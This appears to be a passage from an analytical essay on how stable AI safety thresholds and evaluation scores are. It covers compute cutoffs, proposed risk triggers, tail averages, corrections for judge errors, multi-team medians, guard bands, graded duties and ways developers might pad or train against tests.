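where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

This formula uses no test results, so misgraded answers, missing items and extra attempts don't affect the outcome. The outcome still jumps at the cutoff, even though the two models in the example would probably have almost the same abilities. The law also has to define what counts as training. California's, for example, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

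The main criticism of compute thresholds is that compute measures the resources used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If efficiency triples every year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss a model trained with that smaller amount. Compute also leaves out the gains from stronger elicitation, and some models above the threshold may pose little danger.

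Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are a first filter. A developer knows its model's training compute before release and cannot lower it by choosing easier test items. The EU's presumption can also be corrected. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

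This is a good reason to use compute to decide who has to test, since a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary assessment, but a poor reason to use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. The corrections also depend on the judgments and test scores that a compute threshold is meant to avoid, so the EU's rule is fully stable only where nobody contests the presumption.

### A proposal for common thresholds

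Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For misuse, they start from expected yearly harm. Each type of attack j contributes

Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ,

the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

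In their cyber example, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. They compare this increase with the $1 billion figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the increase below that figure, access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The comparison is rough because the law's figure refers to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total for mostly small crimes.

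Because the factors multiply, a small error in one of them causes only a proportionate error in that attack's expected harm, but the plausible errors are large. The 90% interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the permitted exposure falls from about 7.4% to 0.74% across that range. Most other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. Their verdict that public access exceeds $1 billion holds across the whole range, but they describe the verdict on restricted access as sensitive to calibration.

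Their lowest cyber trigger uses the rate at which a model completes the 32-step network attack, not the harm estimate. It requires stronger safeguards once that rate is distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per run and the number of runs fixed in advance. To keep a single noisy run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, to exceed zero.

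This safeguard does not work, because the lower end exceeds zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in n runs, the lower end of a 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n),

which is 0.25% for ten runs. The rule is therefore an any-success verdict, and its result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would trigger the rule in 40% of ten-run tests and in more than 99% of hundred-run tests.

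Anterola and colleagues defend a yes-or-no trigger on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack even once, and that any specific rate, such as 5%, would be harder to justify. One genuine completion proves that a model can carry out the attack. The verdict on Mythos Preview was also stable, since either its 6 completions in 10 runs or the 3 in 10 found by an earlier evaluation would have triggered the rule. If the rule instead required the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten runs, and GPT-5.5, with two, would not have triggered it.

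For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to set any numerical threshold. An attack has six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and current tests mostly measure the stages where information is the main obstacle. There are no agreed AI tests for formulating and delivering a weapon. The overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, so a tenfold error in one unmeasured stage makes the overall figure wrong by a factor of ten.

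For automated AI research, they propose measuring AI progress, establishing a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. They consider this compatible with all three companies' thresholds. As with the time-horizon trend, the stability of this trigger would depend on how many models the fit includes. Suppose a capability index has risen by 10 points a year, a new model appears every four months, and the trigger is 20 points a year. If testers fit a line to the last four models, a 2-point error in the newest model's score changes the estimated rate by 1.8 points a year. If they use the last seven, the same error changes it by only 0.6 points a year. But if progress doubled in speed, the four-model line would take a year to reach the trigger, and the seven-model line would take two.

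## Scores and rules that jump less

Most ways to make a score or a rule jump less, including fitting a trend to more models, add delay, cost money or reduce sensitivity to rare failures.

### Averaging over the worst requests

Averaging the worst 10 of 200 requests (the worst 5%), instead of taking the maximum, cuts the effect of any single request to a tenth, whether that request is faulty or truly dangerous.

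The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar change to its ozone standard in 1997. Under the old rule, an area complied if ozone exceeded the limit on no more than one day a year, averaged over three years. Compliance could change from year to year with the weather, which disrupted programmes to reduce pollution. The agency switched to a high concentration averaged over three years. Unlike a count of days, this distinguishes a day far above the limit from one just above it.

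The agency also estimated how much more harm a more stable rule would allow. In nine urban areas, about 180,000 children would suffer a moderate loss of lung function if the rule used each year's third-highest daily value, 200,000 with the fourth-highest and 220,000 with the fifth-highest. The agency accepted several days above the limit because ozone has no clear threshold below which it is harmless, and said that objections to allowing those days would matter more for a pollutant that had one. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone*, the 2015 revision, kept the fourth-highest value. Abusive text likewise has no clear threshold for harm, but a single set of working instructions for a pathogen may be enough to cause a disaster.

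A tail average is also biased upward if testers use the same attempts to choose the worst requests and to score them. Suppose each of 200 requests succeeds in 1% of attempts, and testers make 100 attempts at each. The true average of the worst ten (5%) is 1%, because all requests are equally bad. But some requests will have three, four or five successes by luck, and the ten highest will average about 3.4%.

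Adding attempts per request reduces the bias, but adding requests does not. With 1,000 attempts at each request, the ten highest rates average about 1.7%. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, describe the same pattern in finance, where analysts simulate many market scenarios and run further simulations within each one to revalue a portfolio. There, the bias depends on the number of samples within each scenario.

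Splitting the attempts removes the overstatement. Testers use the first 50 attempts at each request to choose the ten worst requests, then score those ten using only the other 50. Luck in the first half has no effect on the second, so the expected score is the correct 1%.

However, splitting can understate the tail when failures are rare. In the 200-request example, with ten weak requests and 190 safe ones, only about four of the weak requests succeed at least once in their first 50 attempts. Most of the ten chosen requests are then safe, so the expected score is about 0.4% instead of 1%. On average, the unsplit score is never below the true tail average and the split score is never above it, so testers can publish both as a range. They can also swap the two halves and average the results, which uses every attempt.

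For prompt searches, evaluators should split the items instead, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues scored the outcome of such a search on held-out items, and the result was on average only 0.03 to 0.09 percentage points too low at each of the four search budgets they tried.

### Success at every number of tries

Testers who made N attempts at a request, c of them successful, can calculate the chance that K randomly chosen attempts include at least one success:

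1 − C(N − c, K)/C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of N. The average over requests gives the score for every K up to N, without any new attempts.

A typical run of the example has ten successes on six requests. Three requests have one success each, two have two and one has three. The score is 0.05% with one try, 0.5% with ten, 1.9% with 50 and 3.0% with 100. Publishing the whole curve, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, prevents anyone from choosing a convenient number of tries, K, and shows where the ranking of two models changes. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5 7B, but that this changed after 1,000 samples per question.

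A policy still needs a rule for turning the curve into a decision. It could require action if the score reaches 1% with ten tries or 3% with 100, although two cutoffs give two chances of a false alarm. The curve is least stable at its end, so testers should make more attempts than the largest K in the policy.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge-error formula given earlier turns the true success rate α into the share p of answers that the judge marks as successes. Solving it for α gives the correction:

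α = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents the correction in this form and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction works only if the judge is better than random guessing. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. An error in p becomes an error 1/J times as large in the corrected score.

The two error rates are also estimates, because testers get them by comparing the judge with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

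[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of answers the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled. Suppose the true rate is 20%, the judge marked 2,000 answers, and people labelled 200 answers of each type. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the corrected score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR is 45%, the standard error is 31 points, which makes the score useless.

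Some judges in use are this poor. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models found between 6% and 65%. J cannot exceed the TPR, so for a judge with a TPR of 6%, a one-point error in the marked rate becomes an error of at least 17 points in the corrected score. The paper recommends publishing the judge's accuracy on human-labelled answers alongside every attack success rate.

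Rates of rare failures are hard to correct, even with a good judge. If the judge in the 200-request example has an FPR of 0.1%, the correction turns a marked rate of 0.15% back into the true 0.05%. But estimating that FPR with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 human-labelled harmless answers. Best-of-K scores are even harder to correct. With 100 tries and an FPR of 3.9%, the lowest that Mu measured, a judge with independent errors would mark 98.1% of safe requests and 99.3% of weak ones as broken, so J at the request level would be only about 0.01.

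The correction also fails when the judge marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If such a judge has no false positives, a marked rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 10%, but a marked rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

Researchers disagree about whether testers can measure a judge's error rates once and use them for several models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new data as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on two open models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and a comparison using shared error rates got the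 direction of the difference between the models wrong with high confidence. Safety testers should therefore expect to need new labels for each model, and probably for each attack method.

### Rereading the answers that decide the verdict

When successes are rare, having experts reread the answers that the judge marked as successes takes less work than estimating the judge's error rates. In a typical run of the example, the judge marks ten of 20,000 answers as successes. Rereading those ten removes false alarms, and testers can start with any answer whose relabeling would be enough to reverse the verdict.

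Several answers marked as harmful are much stronger evidence than one that a request really produced a harmful answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed only 1,437 of 6,642 marked answers (22%) as harmful. If each marked answer had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, collecting five instead of one would raise the chance that at least one was harmful from 22% to 71%. Errors on the same request are often related, so the real gain is smaller, but the paper still recommends collecting several marked answers instead of stopping at the first.

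Rereading only marked successes can lower a score but never raise it. Finding missed successes is much harder. If experts read 300 randomly chosen unmarked answers and find no success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the missed rate, which could still mean 200 missed successes among 20,000 answers. Rereading the answers that the judge came closest to marking is more efficient. The policy should specify in advance which answers experts will reread, because otherwise a developer could see the result first and order a rereading only if it dislikes it.

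### A median over test teams

A regulator could also commission scores from several independent teams and use the median. With five teams, two can make serious mistakes without pushing the median outside the range of the other three teams' scores. If all five teams are equally accurate and their errors are normally distributed, the median's standard error is about 20% larger than the mean's.

Taking the median can make a score much less sensitive to a high result. If five teams report attack success rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 60%, the median is 3%. The fifth team may have a faulty judge, or it may have found an attack that the others missed. A median therefore suits teams that measure the same thing with the same effort. When the aim is to find the strongest attack, the other teams should try to reproduce the high result, and it should count in full if they confirm it.

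### Probabilities, buffers and second tests

Changing the rule can help even if the score stays the same. On the 200-task hacking test with a threshold of 20%, a policy could replace the yes-or-no flag with the estimated probability that the model has crossed the threshold. This probability is 13% after 34 passes, 18% after 35, 23% after 36 and 50% after 40. Regrading one task changes it by several percentage points, instead of flipping a flag. The probability is easy to calculate, but it accounts only for sampling error, and a policy that acts when it reaches, say, 10% still has a jump at that point.

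A safety buffer also moves the jump. JCGM calls it a guard band, the interval between the limit and the measured value at which an inspector stops accepting items. The rule-out rule described earlier, which raises the flag at 31 passes instead of 40, has a buffer of 4.5 percentage points. It reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. More test items allow a narrower buffer for sampling error, but the part that covers weak elicitation must remain.

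A second test can reduce both kinds of error. iTeh's *Statistical methods*, a summary of a standard for checking whether products meet requirements, describes such a two-stage procedure. On the hacking test, evaluators could clear a model with 30 passes or fewer and flag one with 50 or more. Anything in between would require a second test of 800 new tasks, with a 20% cutoff. A model with a true pass rate of 15% would then be falsely flagged less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 3% under a single test. The chance of missing a model with a true rate of 25% would fall from 4% to about 0.1%. A model at exactly 20% would still be flagged about half the time, and 91% of such models would need the second test, with the delay and expense of 800 more tasks.

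### Separate levels for imposing and lifting safeguards

Developers test models repeatedly, so a model with a score near the threshold can gain and lose its safeguards several times. Home thermostats avoid repeated switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. A policy could likewise impose safeguards at 40 passes and lift them only at 30 or fewer.

Suppose a developer repeatedly tests a model with a true pass rate of 20%, using 200 new tasks each time. With a single cutoff, the verdict changes on about half the tests. With separate levels, it changes on about one test in thirteen, because each test has only a 4% chance of lifting existing safeguards.

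The drawback is that a model that has really become safer keeps its safeguards for longer. Two models that both pass 35 tasks can also be treated differently, depending on their earlier results. A policy also needs a rule for whether a new model inherits its predecessor's status. If new models don't inherit it, a developer could escape the lower level by renaming the model.

### Duties that rise with the score

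A graded duty removes the jump itself. Suppose human reviewers read a share of the conversations that an automatic filter flags as suspicious, and reading all of them would cost $10 million a year. The table compares three rules for the hacking test when regrading one task raises the result from 39 passes to 40.

| Rule | Share reviewed at 39 passes | Share reviewed at 40 passes | Change in yearly cost |
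|---|---|---|---|
| Full review from 20% | 0% | 100% | $10 million |
| Another fifth at 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28% | 40% | 60% | $2 million |
| Steady rise from 10% to 30% | 47.5% | 50% | $250,000 |

The steps make each jump smaller but create five places where one can occur. Under the steady rise, a single task changes the duty by 2.5 points when the model is anywhere between 10% and 30%. A rerun with new tasks would still typically move the duty by about 14 points because of sampling error, but $10 million no longer depends on one disputed answer.

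Grading a safeguard by degree works only if a half-implemented safeguard provides a reasonable share of the protection. Reviewing half of the suspicious conversations may stop many attackers who need several attempts. But encrypting half of a company's copies of a model provides almost no protection, because a thief can take an unencrypted copy.

Other duties have no intermediate level. A developer either releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it, or keeps them. It cannot recall copies after a release, but if it waits and a later test shows that waiting was a mistake, it can still release the weights. Wide buffers and second tests are therefore more valuable for this decision than for others. A policy can also widen access in stages before a release, for example first to a few vetted researchers and then to the public through a service that the developer can shut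 down.

### Padding, omission and training

The calculations so far mostly treat errors as accidents, but developers and their critics both have reasons to influence a score. The next table shows how many requests each would have to control to change the outcome of a test with 200 requests and a trigger at 10%. The safe model never gives a harmful answer. The dangerous model always gives one on 40 of the requests and never on the others. Someone who controls a request can decide its result, for example by corrupting the judge's marks.

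| Score | Requests to control for a false alarm about the safe model | Requests to control to clear the dangerous model | Harmless requests to add to clear the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts, or best of 100 tries | 20 | 21 | 201 |
| 95th percentile | 11 | 30 | 600 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 40 | 7,801 |
| Average of the worst ten requests | 1 | 40 | no number is enough |
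| Maximum | 1 | 40 | no number is enough |
| Median of five teams' averages (40 requests each) | 12, in three teams | 15, in three teams | 123, in three teams |

The scores that are hardest to push below the trigger are the easiest to push above it. A developer cannot lower a maximum by adding harmless requests, but a critic who controls just one request can raise a false alarm. Pushing a plain average across the trigger takes control of about the same number of requests in either direction, but a developer can also lower the average by adding harmless requests. In the typical run of the 200-request example, the score is exactly at the 3% trigger, so one extra harmless request lowers it to 2.99% and clears the model.

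If a policy defines the tail as a fixed number of requests, such as the worst ten, instead of a share, padding no longer works. But the average of the worst ten tends to rise as testers add more requests that might fail, so it can be compared only between tests of the same size. Fixing the item list in advance protects every score in the table against both padding and omission.

Someone who can reach three teams can shift the median by corrupting fewer requests than it would take to shift the plain average by the same amount. The median is more robust when only one team is corrupt. If one team reported a success on all 40 of its requests, the pooled average for the safe model would be 20%, but the median would stay at zero.

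Adding data can also change rankings. Huang and colleagues, who studied dropped votes, cite work in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

Training against the test is harder to prevent, because the developer changes the model and leaves the data alone. If the score is an average, the developer can train the model to refuse only the 21 easiest of the 40 dangerous requests. If it is a maximum, the developer has to deal with all 40, but the model may still answer reworded versions. If the policy uses a quantile, the developer can train the model so that all the remaining failures fall just beyond it, as banks did with losses under value at risk.

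Secret test items help to detect such training. Suppose a model never fails on 200 published requests but fails on 10 of 200 secret ones of the same kind. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, all ten failures would fall among the secret requests by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. But outsiders cannot check whether secret items are valid, and a developer that runs the test on its own servers may see them. Testers therefore need to replace the items regularly, which makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

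Even if the test items are secret, a developer can keep training a model until it scores just below a published cutoff. Duties that increase gradually with the score reduce the incentive to do this, because a model at 19% then has nearly the same obligations as one at 21%.

### A short stability report

Anyone who publishes a score that triggers an obligation could add a one-page stability report with four entries:

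1. the decision breakdown point in both directions;
2. the items or answers with the most influence on the verdict;
3. the rerun reversal rate, meaning how often a new run of the test gives the opposite verdict;
4. the results under other reasonable analyses, from a list fixed before the test.

The next table applies it to the typical run of the 200-request example, under a policy that requires action when 3% of requests succeed within 100 tries.

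| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Score and verdict | 6 of 200 requests (3.0%), action required |
| Marks to change to clear the model | 1 of 20,000 (0.005%) |
| Marks to change to raise the alarm if no attempt had succeeded | 6 of 20,000 (0.03%) |
| Most influential answers | the only success on each of three requests |
| Rerun reversal rate | about 28% |
| Same attempts, scored at 50 tries | 1.9%, no action |
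| One of the six requests left out as invalid | 5 of 199 (2.5%), no action |

Experts should reread the ten successes before anyone acts, starting with the three that would each reverse the verdict if they turned out not to be real. Even if all ten are real, the result is weak evidence of whether the model is above or below 3%, so a second test is worth running.

The rerun reversal rate is the entry that takes the most work to measure, because a full rerun requires another 20,000 attempts. Resampling the recorded attempts needs no new ones but can be badly wrong. In this run, it would treat the 194 requests without a success as perfectly safe, so the simulated score could reach 3% only if all six of the others succeeded again. That happens 18% of the time, so the estimated reversal rate would be 82% instead of 28%.

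Recent papers already include parts of such a report, though for benchmarks and leaderboards rather than policy triggers. Oh calculates breakdown points for model comparisons, and Huang and colleagues identify the votes that decide a ranking.

Xu and colleagues propose a standard report for leaderboards that includes how often each model takes each rank across resamples of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place at 79.2%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, while the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. The report puts 13 of the 173 models in the leading group. It does not cover how results would vary if the models answered again or the judge graded the answers again, which a safety trigger would also need.

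*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports both the share of 700 harmful prompts whose answers score above a harm cutoff and the quantiles of the harm scores up to the 99th percentile. The quantiles let readers see whether a few answers are very harmful even when the share is low.

In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) ran three models on two tests of social bias, first in full and then with various ways of saving computing power. Processing more questions at once changed accuracy by at most 0.35 points. Storing the models' numbers in four bits lowered it by 2.4 to 7.05 points in five of six cases. They also shortened the tests by keeping different selections of items. For one model, the standard deviation between selections was 0.8 points with half the items and 2.9 points with about an eighth. A developer that shortens a test to save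 money could therefore move a score near the cutoff to either side, depending on which items it keeps.
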